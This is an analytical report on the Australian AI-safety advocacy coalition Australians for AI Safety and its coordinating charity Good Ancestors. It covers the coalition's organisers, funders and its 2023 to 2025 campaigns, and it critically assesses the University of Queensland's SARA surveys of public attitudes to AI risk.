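# Australians for AI Safety and Good Ancestors: who organises the coalition, and how it fits Australian AI safety advocacy

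## Good Ancestors, Greg Sadler and the running of the coalition

Australians for AI Safety is a coalition of AI researchers, public figures and other citizens. Since July 2023, they have signed open letters and joint submissions to Australian governments about the risks of advanced AI. Good Ancestors, a small charity that long called itself Good Ancestors Policy or GAP, coordinates the coalition, and the charity's chief executive, Greg Sadler, is the coalition's spokesperson. The first letter went to Ed Husic, who was the responsible minister until May 2025. According to the coalition's press release *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), his successor, Senator Tim Ayres, received a later letter on his first day in the job, with a copy for Andrew Charlton, the new assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy.

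Readers of the letters need to know three terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or future. A catastrophe can fall far short of human extinction. *Horizon 2* (2025), Good Ancestors' cyber security submission to the Department of Home Affairs, sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion in economic cost.

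An AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Good Ancestors wanted Australia to copy Britain's. The charity's *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) proposes an institute that would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on frontier AI safety and work with its counterparts abroad. The charity's *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) puts the cost at $8 million to $50 million a year. Australia announced an institute in November 2025.

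In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails, which are legally binding duties for high-risk AI. The coalition wants a dedicated Australian AI Act to put them into force. Consultation closed in October 2024, and Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, urged the government to legislate in the next sitting period. Two years later, binding rules were again at the proposal stage. The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) reported academics' reactions to AI safety mandates that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had proposed.

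Many of the helpers and donors come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. A large part of the movement ranks risks from advanced AI near the top of its priorities.

### Who does what

Good Ancestors has described its part in the coalition differently over the years. Its *Safe and Responsible AI* says that the coalition wrote its own letter in 2023 and that the charity "volunteered its support and expertise", with Sadler acting as a spokesperson. In March 2025, when the coalition opened its federal election campaign, the charity told fellow effective altruists that it had been leading the coordination for several months. It also offered campaigners in other countries the use of "our signature/scorecard platform", the software used for the letter and for a website showing where candidates stood. Five months later, Good Ancestors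 told Home Affairs, more modestly, that it was "helping to organise" the coalition.

Some of that variation probably reflects the audience, since a charity asking its supporters for help has more reason to say who is doing the work than one writing to a government department. But the contact details suggest that the work also became more concentrated. In July 2023 the launch notice, *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), listed two contacts, Sadler and Alexander Saeri. By August 2024 the coalition's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), listed only Sadler. "Helping" implies that there were other organisers, but the charity did not name them to Home Affairs.

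Of the coalition's tasks, drafting the letters is the least documented. Neither the charity nor the coalition names a drafter in its accounts of the letters, and no other public source found so far does. The 2023 account credits the coalition as a whole, and the May 2025 release uses the word "organised", which could mean anything from writing the text to collecting names. The charity employs policy staff and made the same two requests in its own submissions, so it is a fair guess that its people wrote at least the 2025 letter.

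In March 2025 the charity publicly asked people with a connection to Australia to sign, and said it especially valued experts and public figures. It is not known who approached individual professors in 2025 or in 2023. The charity also recruited people to write to government in their own names. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* reports that about 50 people had attended the charity's workshops by the time the first letter came out, and that roughly 70% of them said they would otherwise have been unlikely to make a submission. The organisers collected that feedback themselves, from people who had chosen to attend. Sadler gave a similar session with Effective Altruism Sydney for the 2024 guardrails consultation, and the invitation, *Help shape Australia's AI laws*, offered draft materials.

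The phrase "our signature/scorecard platform" establishes who hosted the platform in 2025, but not who built or paid for the 2023 website.

Press contact is the best documented task. The August 2024 release names Sadler as both the coalition's spokesperson and the charity's chief executive. The May 2025 release gives the same telephone number but lists it under Good Ancestors Policy, and its closing "about" note describes the charity but not the coalition. It also promotes the charity's white paper as the detailed version of the letter. In public, the two divide the work roughly so that the coalition supplies a short list of requests with many signatories and the charity supplies the costings, legal analysis and policy design.

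Good Ancestors gives testimony in its own name rather than the coalition's. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*, which lists evidence to the 2024 Senate inquiry into AI, records the coalition's submission as number 96 and the charity's as number 105. Sadler appeared on 16 August 2024 with Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests AI models. Senators asked them for follow-up answers on subjects from deepfakes to the funding of a safety institute, and all five sets of answers were in the names of Good Ancestors Policy and Harmony Intelligence. The coalition's press release about the hearing nevertheless quoted Sadler as the coalition's spokesperson, so a journalist working from it could easily have reported that the coalition had testified.

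The coalition does not appear to be a separate legal entity. Its press releases list no company number, board or accounts, and it invites people to sign a letter but offers no membership. It seems to be a shared name and a list of signatories, which the charity's staff maintain between campaigns. A commenter on the 2023 launch notice, who was evidently involved, wrote that the letter had provided "a vehicle to talk to other experts and government advisors" who were less focused on safety.

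Outsiders treat the coalition as a separate body. Two synods of the Uniting Church in Australia, which ran a postcard campaign aimed at Ayres, named Good Ancestors, Australians for AI Safety and Global Shield as partners. Sadler runs Good Ancestors, speaks for Australians for AI Safety, and holds a board or advisory seat at Global Shield. The church's leaflet gave readers no way of knowing this, so they would reasonably have counted three separate organisations.

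### The charity behind the name

Good Ancestors Policy Ltd is almost certainly the company that coordinates the coalition, although some sources give the charity a different name. Hansard, the official transcript of Parliament, lists Sadler as chief executive of the "Good Ancestors Project" in his testimony, and Pocock repeated that name. CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* (2026), an entry on a site that republishes charity register data, describes a company with almost exactly that name, but gives the Wollemi Foundation's website and lists other charities as the beneficiaries. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026) gives a different business number and the website that Sadler's charity uses. Parliament's list of follow-up answers from the same hearing also uses "Good Ancestors Policy". The name in Hansard is either a mistake or an established informal name; organisers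 of the 2023 workshops used it too. Both companies are based in the Melbourne suburb of Parkdale, and CivicGraph's board data for The Good Ancestors Project Ltd includes Luke Freeman, who is now on the staff of Sadler's charity.

The charity was tiny when the coalition began. For 2023 CivicGraph shows one full-time-equivalent employee, six volunteers and spending of A$146,000.

Sadler previously spent 15 years in the Australian public service, according to Good Ancestors' pitch to donors on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects in public view. That career included senior positions on catastrophic risk, the COVID-19 response, cyber and critical infrastructure security, and counter-terrorism, as well as a period as a senior political adviser. Besides Global Shield, he has board or advisory roles at Ashgro, ALLFED and Effective Altruism Australia. His colleagues include Nathan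 Sherburn; Freeman, who used to run the donor organisation Giving What We Can; and Emily Grundy, a former AI governance researcher at MIT. Recent grants paid for the appointments of Freeman and Grundy.

Good Ancestors estimates that about 80% of its effort goes to AI safety. Much of the rest goes to pandemics and other disasters. Its public emphasis has shifted slightly. In its *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (October 2023), the charity introduced itself as "dedicated to reducing existential risk". Its 2025 introduction to Home Affairs still mentioned the long-term future of humanity, but not existential risk.

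According to the Manifund pitch, the charity's staff look for problems where a policy change would matter greatly, where change is currently possible, and where a small group has something to add. They adapt existing research to Australia and have recently begun doing their own, partly, they say, "to boost credibility". This research included a survey of 64 experts on how well Australian law would cope with five AI threats, which the charity used in its Home Affairs submission. Staff then pursue what they call an "inside game" of direct contact with advisers, officials and ministers, and an "outside game" of work with the media and sympathetic groups, which by then included churches, unions, animal advocates and youth organisations. The pitch does not name the coalition, but open letters and an election scorecard clearly belong to the outside game.

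The charity reports that the two tracks reinforce each other. Officials have told its staff that they had heard "similar" ideas from other sources, and Good Ancestors takes these "echoes" as a sign that the outside work is reaching them. That may be right, but an official who hears the same request from a church, a union and a policy charity cannot easily tell how many people arrived at it separately. The official may mistake it for three independent judgements when the charity influenced all of them, though the church and the union may still hold the view sincerely.

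Outsiders can check few of the results that the charity claims. In a document written to raise money, it says that government has used its briefs in internal decisions, that it persuaded government to change a fund's rules so that grants could cover catastrophic risks, and that its meetings with elected officials rose roughly tenfold in a year, though it does not give the starting number. It adds that not all of the evidence can be public, which is normal for lobbying.

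### Who pays

The largest grant on record came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American funder with roots in effective altruism. It recommended two grants to the charity, totalling $582,000 over two years, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy*, part of an online database of grants, dates them to December 2024, gives their total as $580,236 and lists another grant of $171,000 that year.

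Other known sums are small. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants round for its readers' projects, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that 42 of 654 applications succeeded. Sadler's received $65,000, according to *Greg Sadler*, an index page to the blog's archive. A donor on Manifund gave $5,000, the last of a budget the site had provided for grants to others. The donor argued that Australian policy attracts too little money because most funders live in Britain and the United States, and that Australia can serve as a test bed, as it did for plain tobacco packaging. The donor also disclosed a friendship with a former employee of the charity, and thought it "reasonably likely" that the charity would shut down anyway.

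The British AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, funded the charity's research on novel AI risks. The charity does not give the amount. This means a foreign government body has funded the group that was urging Australia to set up its own such institute. The charity says the money was for research, and nothing suggests that any of it went to campaigning.

Tax is part of the reason for looking abroad. Good Ancestors' *Donation FAQs* explains that Australians cannot claim a deduction for gifts to charities that work on existential risk. The charity has lobbied for a change, which would benefit it directly, and counts a recommendation in a government review among its successes.

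Good Ancestors says it does not want more than half of its funding to come from a single donor, but the published figures do not show whether it has kept to that. Open Philanthropy's money averages $291,000 a year, so the charity would need at least that much from other sources. The Astral Codex Ten and Manifund grants total $70,000. The British research money, private gifts and the further $171,000, if it came from another funder, could make up much of the difference. The 2023 accounts are too early to help, showing income of A$695,000, of which only A$27,000 counted as donations, and CivicGraph does not break down the rest.

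The American funder probably found a group that already agreed with it, rather than writing the coalition's requests. The coalition and Sadler were both calling for a safety institute by August 2024, four months before the date given for the large grants, and the charity had asked for a national AI safety lab in 2023. None of the grant descriptions mention the signatories, many of whom have university posts and reputations of their own. The money does help explain why a charity with several interests spends four-fifths of its time on AI safety, and why Australia has a full-time organiser for the cause.

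It also makes the coalition fragile. The charity told donors that without new support it would carry on with less capacity, and the coalition has no other visible source of staff, software or a spokesperson. The half-share rule protects against losing one funder, but much less against losing several at once. Open Philanthropy, the blog's readers and the Manifund donors are all part of effective altruism, follow many of the same arguments, and could lose interest at about the same time.

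## Three campaigns: the 2023 letter, the 2024 Senate inquiry and the 2025 election

### 2023: a letter to the minister

On 1 June 2023 the government opened a public consultation on "safe and responsible AI", which ran until 26 July, and released a discussion paper and a report by the Chief Scientist. Earlier that week the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Academics and executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had signed it. In *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, the press release for the Australians for AI Safety letter, Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum in Melbourne, complained that the government's 42-page paper left out "the main thing people are talking about".

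The letter came out on 21 July. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, it asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, to address "uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside other known risks", to work with other countries on international governance, and to support research into AI safety. It did not ask for a new law or agency. Good Ancestors went further in its own submission to the consultation, calling for an Australian laboratory to assess and build safe models, and a legal system that held people accountable for harm caused by AI.

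The press release describes the signatories as individuals and organisations from across Australia's AI expert community, but doesn't give their number. One signatory, Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence at Deakin University, wanted regulation to require transparency from AI laboratories.

The charity provided Sadler for interviews, including two on ABC radio, and ran workshops in Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere to help people write their own submissions. Most attendees thought they would probably not have written one otherwise, and roughly 75% said they were now likely or very likely to do so, which the organisers defined as a chance of more than 80%. If the 75% applies to all of the roughly 50 people who had attended by the launch, and everyone who said they were likely to make a submission did so, the workshops produced about 37 of the 510 submissions the government received.

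These answers show that people liked the workshop and what they intended to do, but not how many followed through. People who have just been helped with a task may well understate how likely they were to do it alone. Nobody appears to have checked the forecasts against the submissions that arrived. One submission that did come out of a community effort is in *Submission to government* by z0u (2023), who worked on it with the AI Safety Melbourne community and thought the government underestimated existential risk.

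As part of the coalition's complaint about Husic, Sadler said in the press release that the minister had dismissed the possibility of catastrophic or existential harm as "darkly negative", but did not say when or where. Reporting on the letter for the radio program The Wire, Mulheron (2023) also took the phrase from the coalition's spokesperson. The phrase does not appear in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, the transcript of a television appearance on the day the consultation opened. Koch began by reading out the extinction statement. When he asked what the risk was, Husic talked about Robodebt, a government scheme that had used a simple algorithm to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. He never mentioned extinction. The quotation is therefore second-hand, but the transcript supports the broader complaint that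 the minister was passing over the subject.

Some researchers thought he was right. Tim Miller, who jointly led a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, told Information Age (2023) that it was "ridiculous" to treat AI on the same level as nuclear war and pandemics. He said those could happen tomorrow, whereas an AI that formed its own goals and destroyed humanity was speculative. He argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already doing, mostly to poor people and people of colour, and suited companies that wanted their products to sound powerful. Miller was responding to the American statement, about seven weeks before the Australian letter, but his objection would apply to much of the letter too.

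Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University who had signed the American statement, replied in the same article that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that nobody regulated AI, whereas no government would let private companies develop nuclear weapons for profit without oversight. He wanted regulators to monitor AI for dangerous capabilities such as hacking and deception. That is a good argument for regulating AI, but it does not answer the charge of distraction, because a government could regulate AI heavily and still neglect the people Miller had in mind.

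The Australian letter comes closer to meeting it by using the word "alongside" in its second request. Sadler said the signatories wanted AI safety to be "part of the mix". On this view, present harms matter as much as Miller thought, and a government does not have to choose between them and other risks. That is plainly true of some measures. The transparency Dazeley asked for would help both a welfare recipient contesting a decision and a tester looking for dangerous capabilities. Research money and a minister's time are harder to share, and the four requests include no guidance on dividing them. Miller's other premise, that the most powerful AI anyone knew how to build "predicts word sequences", has held up much less well than his point about who gets hurt.

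Dynamic Business covered the letter in *Aussie AI safety leaders rally for greater regulation and research*, which followed the press release closely, and The Guardian mentioned the coalition. The government's position also shifted. In its January 2024 interim response to the consultation, it accepted that existing regulation did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models and wrote of "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". This largely met the coalition's first request.

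In November 2023, Australia joined 27 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. Less than four months earlier, a commenter on the coalition's launch notice had thought it "essentially certain" that Australia would be a sceptical voice in any such negotiations. The letter from local experts may have made signing easier, but it was probably not the main reason, as the British invitation is a simpler explanation.

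### 2024: the Senate inquiry

Once the government had acknowledged the risk, the coalition asked for an AI Safety Institute to deal with it. This was the central request in a joint submission that more than 40 Australian AI experts made under the coalition's name to a Senate inquiry. The Senate had resolved on 26 March 2024 to hold the inquiry, which covered the adoption of AI, including its opportunities and harms. The experts argued that people too often learn lessons only after something goes wrong, and that Australia could not risk doing so with systems approaching or surpassing human abilities.

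Good Ancestors lodged its own longer submission, which covered how to set up the institute and other subjects, including the safety screening of synthetic DNA. Sadler and Soroush Pour gave evidence on 16 August. Sadler praised the National AI Centre, an existing government body, but said that its job of promoting adoption competed with safety. He wanted a separate institute, similar to Britain's, for "frontier safety risks with next generation models". In the Australians for AI Safety press release about the hearing, Pour warned that the next generation of models could pose grave risks to public safety and said that an institute would help to create "a powerful new export industry".

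At least one senator was receptive to them. David Pocock, an independent on the committee, said "That seems very doable to me" after hearing what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes. In his additional comments to the committee's report that November, he wrote that the committee had heard strong evidence for a national AI safety centre. He quoted Sadler's case for the British model, and no other witness's, and in the next line recommended that the government fund such a centre in the next federal budget.

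This is the best documented case of the campaign's influence, because the testimony and the recommendation appear in the same official document. It is still only one senator's recommendation, and others made similar arguments to the inquiry. Lee Hickin of Microsoft said it would be valuable to join the international network of institutes, and several other submissions supported a body to evaluate AI models. Pocock might have reached the same view without Sadler, though he used Sadler's words to explain it.

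The committee's main report was less supportive of an institute. Its chapter on regulation, Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, noted that a number of participants had called for an oversight body "such as an AI safety institute", citing Sadler's testimony and the coalition's submission, but did not recommend one. It also cited Good Ancestors' submission on what Australia had agreed to at Bletchley and for a University of Queensland survey finding that the public wanted audits of AI systems. In their conclusions, the senators accepted that frontier models might have capabilities, such as designing chemical weapons, that threatened public safety on a large scale.

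The committee went further on legislation than the coalition's submission had. The government's September proposals paper had set out three ways to impose mandatory guardrails: amending existing laws, passing a framework law, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy. The committee chose the single Act. It also wanted the law to class general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, as high-risk. People worried about frontier AI would have welcomed this, but the committee was mostly concerned about the developers' secrecy, their market power and their use of copyrighted and personal material without permission. *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Senate committee's own publication, lists Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator, as chair. A committee led by the governing party had therefore endorsed an AI Act four months before the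 coalition made it an election demand.

The coalition made no joint submission on the proposals paper. Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* explains that the consultation was less than half as long as the 2023 one and left no time to coordinate members' views. The charity responded alone and warned that a single set of guardrails for every model, developer and deployer would probably regulate some too much and others too little.

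The Australian Government (2026) responded to the inquiry in March 2026. It grouped Pocock's recommendation with eleven others under AI safety and regulation, and pointed to the institute it had by then funded. It did not say that the recommendation had prompted its decision to fund the institute.

### 2025: the election

The third campaign began on 24 March 2025, ahead of the federal election in May. Good Ancestors told supporters that forecasts gave about a 40% chance of a hung parliament. It said independents and small parties would then hold the balance of power, so their promises would matter more. It also said it had tailored the campaign's requests to what was realistic in Australian politics.

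The signatories wanted the next government to create an AI Safety Institute and pass an Australian AI Act. The best-known name in the launch release, Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), is Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. In his quoted comment, he argues that without an institute Australia would have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future", and he does not mention extinction. Paul Salmon, a professor who studies human factors in complex systems, supported both requests.

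This time, any member of the public could sign the letter. By May the organisers counted "hundreds" of signatories, including AI experts, public figures and concerned citizens. The 2024 submission had fewer signatories, but all of them were experts, so the larger total does not show that expert support had grown.

The letter's main argument is a comparison with aviation. People board aeroplanes because they trust the testing and regulation behind them, and the industry flourished as a result. The signatories argued that Australians hesitate to use AI because nobody has built the equivalent for it. The comparison helps counter the assumption that safety rules must hold an industry back. It applies less well to the institute, because aviation inspectors know a good deal about why aircraft fail, whereas the coalition itself described frontier systems as opaque and hard to predict. An institute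 would have to develop many of its tests before it could certify anything, so the public might wait some time for that reassurance.

The scorecard, released with the letter, also let voters email local candidates who had not stated a position. Australians for AI Safety published the party results on 30 April in *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Party or candidate | Position on the institute and the Act |
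|---|---|
| Australian Greens | Backed both |
| Animal Justice Party | Backed both |
| Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia | Backed both |
| Trumpet of Patriots | Backed both |
| David Pocock and other independents | Backed both |
| Libertarian Party | Generally opposed, calling them "government schemes" |
| Liberal and National parties | No clear position |
| Labor | No clear position |

The supporters ranged from the Greens to the right-wing populist Trumpet of Patriots, but included neither Labor nor the Liberal and National parties, the two sides that could form a government. In their reply, the Liberal and National parties attacked Labor for holding roundtables and commissioning reports instead of acting, but didn't say what they would do themselves. Taylor Hawkins of Foundations for Tomorrow, an advocacy group, called this "policrastination".

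The organisers later said that "tens of thousands" of Australians had used the scorecard, and took this as a sign that AI safety was becoming a national issue. They did not say how they had counted. Even if the number is right, we can infer little about how people voted from visits to a web page, and the site may have drawn people who already cared about AI safety.

Sadler also wrote for the press during the campaign. In The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, he wrote that "domestic pressure is building", citing as evidence that Australia's AI experts had united in a call for action in March, which was part of his own campaign. Open Forum reposted the article as *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, with an author's note on Sadler.

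Labor won, and on 14 May the letter went to Tim Ayres. Good Ancestors' accompanying *Australian AI Policy White Paper* (2025) repeats the letter's two requests and also proposes recruiting Australian experts from overseas, strengthening the voluntary AI safety standard, bidding to host an international summit and investing in computing infrastructure. It also discusses artificial superintelligence and a global treaty that could cap the capability of AI systems, though the letter does not mention such a cap.

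There is no record of how the new ministers first reacted, if they did. After leaving office, Husic, the previous minister, told a conference that Australia should have "at least our own AI Act", InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector* reported. He had consulted on the subject for two years without producing anything enforceable.

### Did Australia break a promise made in Seoul?

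Throughout the campaign the coalition said that Australia had promised at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul to create an institute, and was the only signatory that had failed to do so. The claim became stronger over time. In August 2024 the coalition said that the summit's participants, including Australia, had committed to "create or expand" institutes. By March 2025 Australia was the only signatory yet to do so. In the May release, Australians for AI Safety said that Husic had personally promised an institute at the summit and that every other signatory had delivered.

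The full texts, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), do not support this claim. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared that they "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". Supporting existing efforts does not commit a country to starting a new one, and a research program would be enough to satisfy the sentence. In an annexed statement, the leaders commended work to create such bodies and said they shared an ambition to build an international network. The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries, again including Australia, referred to cooperating through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". None of the three documents requires any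 country to create an institute. Husic may have gone further in what he said in Seoul, but the coalition's releases do not quote him doing so.

The word "only" is also wrong. Germany signed the declaration, and LawAI, writing after October 2025, described the German institute as still to come. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists Australia among the network's first members, and Germany and Italy, both signatories, only as potential members.

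The coalition told voters and a new minister that Australia had broken its word. It could have said, more accurately, that Australia had joined a network of AI safety institutes without having an institute of its own, which would still have embarrassed the government. UTS (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, described the country's 2024 commitment in roughly those terms, as a commitment to join the network. The coalition's claim made a stronger headline, but it gave officials an easy reason to discount the rest of the letter.

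### From existential risk to trust and productivity

In 2023 the coalition asked a minister to recognise existential risk. By 2025 it was asking for an institute the government could fund and a law it could pass. It changed its requests partly because the first had largely succeeded, at least on paper. Recognition is also easy to grant and hard to follow up, whereas anyone can check whether an institute exists.

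The arguments changed along with the requests. The economic argument had appeared by August 2024, when Sadler said that the government would miss its economic ambitions for AI unless it satisfied Australians that it was working to make AI safe. In January 2025 Good Ancestors made the argument to the Treasury, with estimates that AI adoption could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. By May the coalition was presenting the institute and the Act as ways to achieve the government's productivity agenda. The reasoning was that people who distrust AI will not use it, that slow adoption costs money, and that safety measures would restore trust.

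The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the coalition cited surveys showing that Australians distrust AI and want more regulation, but no evidence that a technical institute testing frontier models would make them more willing to use it. People who worry about scams or deepfakes may hardly notice such a body. The coalition also risks a government treating trust as the goal and looking for cheaper ways to raise it, such as labels and guidance for business, without addressing catastrophic risks. Still, a productivity argument is more useful to a treasurer than one about human extinction, and both support creating the same institute.

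The coalition's requests have since become narrower. In May 2026 more than 125 people signed a letter asking the government to make safety screening a condition of import permits for synthetic DNA and similar material. Good Ancestors had put the idea to the Senate two years earlier. Australians for AI Safety (2026) told the government it could make the change without new legislation.

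## The Survey Assessing Risks from AI and how the coalition uses it

The coalition came to depend more on public opinion as its argument moved from extinction to trust. The survey closest to its concerns is the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), which researchers at the University of Queensland ran in 2024 and again in 2025. The coalition cited it in its August 2024 press release. In its 2025 white paper, Good Ancestors reported SARA's figure that 86% of Australians support a new regulatory body. SARA is probably also the source of the finding on audits that the Senate committee took from Good Ancestors' submission.

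### Who runs it

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the university, leads the team. Alexander Saeri and Jess Graham worked with him on the 2024 survey, in collaboration with a group called Ready Research. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, paid for that survey. Noetel is the only researcher named in the university's two short accounts of the 2025 survey, which omit who paid for it and how the team found its respondents.

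The team has several ties to Good Ancestors. Saeri was one of the two contacts on the launch notice for the coalition's first letter, six months before SARA began collecting answers. Noetel chairs Effective Altruism Australia, according to his University of Queensland staff page, *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*. Sadler, who also has a role there, was its secretary in 2023, according to EAGxAustralia's listing for the conference panel *Effective policy in Australia*. Emily Grundy, now on Good Ancestors' staff, worked with Noetel, Saeri and Graham on *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks. Another co-author, "S. Pour", is almost certainly the Soroush Pour who gave evidence to the Senate beside Sadler in August 2024.

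Sadler is a contributing author of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same researchers. So is Paul Salmon, who backed the coalition's election requests. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Many of its 272 experts became contributing authors. The core team declares no competing interests and says that no author with competing interests took part in the design or analysis. The Commonwealth Bank funded the study, so the team's money no longer comes only from effective altruism.

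SARA is therefore less independent of the coalition than a reader of a press release would assume. Nothing suggests that Good Ancestors paid for the survey, wrote its questions or altered the answers, and the university's ethics committee approved the 2024 survey. But researchers choose what to ask and which results to put in the headline, and these researchers wanted much the same policies as the charity. In *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, an article on the 2024 results, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) recommended an AI safety lab able to audit the most advanced systems, much as Good Ancestors had the year before. Because the coalition is citing allies when it cites SARA, the findings need support from pollsters with less at stake.

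### What Australians said in 2024

The 2024 survey questioned 1,141 adults online between 18 January and 5 February. A commercial panel company recruited them, with quotas to match the population by gender, age group and state or territory. The team then used multilevel regression with poststratification, which estimates how people with each combination of sex, age, state and education would answer and weights those estimates by the number of such people in the census. This corrects for a sample with, say, too many graduates, but not for any difference in outlook between people who join online survey panels and otherwise similar people who don't.

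In the survey's best-known result, 80% agreed that preventing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording closely follows the American one-sentence statement of May 2023. In their article, Noetel and colleagues changed "extinction" to "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and "alongside" to "on par with". The first change widens the claim well beyond extinction, and the second strengthens it, since someone can put two problems on the same list without thinking them equally urgent. People also tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them, particularly when agreeing has no consequences for them.

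About nine in ten respondents (86% in the article) wanted a national body to regulate AI, similar to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines. Two-thirds supported a six-month pause in AI development. Respondents judged AI the third most likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of pandemics and asteroids. About one in three thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause extinction within 50 years.

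The team also asked about 14 possible harms. Respondents worried most about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure also ranked high, while AI-assisted surveillance and biased decisions ranked lowest. Noetel and colleagues concluded that the media and government were focusing on different risks from those Australians thought most important.

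When respondents chose their top three AI priorities for the government, "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first. That option was broad enough to cover anything from a faulty medical chatbot to an engineered pandemic, whereas options such as labelling AI content covered a single measure. At least a quarter of respondents chose a separate option, preventing extinction. The question asked only about government action on AI, so the result does not show that respondents ranked AI above issues such as housing or hospitals.

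Soon after the results came out, one reader told the team that the survey might have led people "to express more concern than they feel", because their answers looked so much like those of existential risk specialists. The reader also found it odd that people who wanted a pause would mostly support developing AI, but only about four in ten supported it and three in ten opposed it.

One of the researchers replied that the results were not very surprising. Members of the public in an earlier forecasting project had put the risk of extinction from AI at about 5%, and most people struggle to distinguish between probabilities from 0.001% to 10%. People may also like a technology and still want the government to guard against its worst dangers, just as Australians support both buying nuclear-powered submarines and banning nuclear weapons. The researcher did not know whether clearer trade-offs in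 the questions would have changed the answers.

The reply explains how the answers can be consistent, but it weakens the extinction result as a forecast. If people cannot distinguish one chance in a hundred thousand from one in ten, an answer of "moderately likely" is evidence that they are worried, but little evidence of how large they think the risk is.

A differently worded poll found somewhat less concern. Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reports that 20% of respondents thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years. Roy Morgan ran that survey with the Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group. By October 2025 the figure was 25%, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). Roy Morgan asked about a shorter period than SARA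 did, which should lower its figure, but "presents a risk" is an easier test to meet than SARA's "moderately likely". SARA's wording may well have raised its result, though a quarter of adults is still a large share.

SARA's more general results match other polls of the time. Its respondents split evenly on whether AI would do more good or harm, with about four in ten on each side. *Australians unconvinced about AI safety* (Burton, 2024) reported in February 2024 on a separate survey of nearly 5,000 people in Australia and New Zealand, in which two in five thought the benefits outweighed the risks. SARA's sample was therefore probably not unusually pessimistic about AI, so if SARA exaggerated concern, particular questions are a more likely cause than the choice of respondents.

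### AI and aircraft: the 2025 survey

The second survey did ask about trade-offs. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% of the 933 respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most would accept even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

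A ten-year delay thus received more support than a six-month pause did in 2024. Support for slowing AI may have grown, but the newer question also included an estimate of how much the delay would reduce the risk. Respondents had to assume that the risk was 5% and that waiting would reduce it tenfold, so the results show what people would choose if the researchers' numbers were right.

The survey is also relevant to the weakest step in the coalition's economic argument, the claim that safety measures would make people more willing to use AI. Nine in ten respondents said that measures such as mandatory testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust. They were predicting their own feelings, however, and the finding came too late for the 2025 election campaign. When asked what stops people using AI, 57% chose privacy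 concerns, which testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities would do little to address, and 32% chose distrust of the companies that make it.

The survey's headline finding was that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compared this with expert estimates of AI's risk, which he described as "at least 4,000 times higher" than aviation's, or 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeated both numbers and cited a technical report compiled in November 2025.

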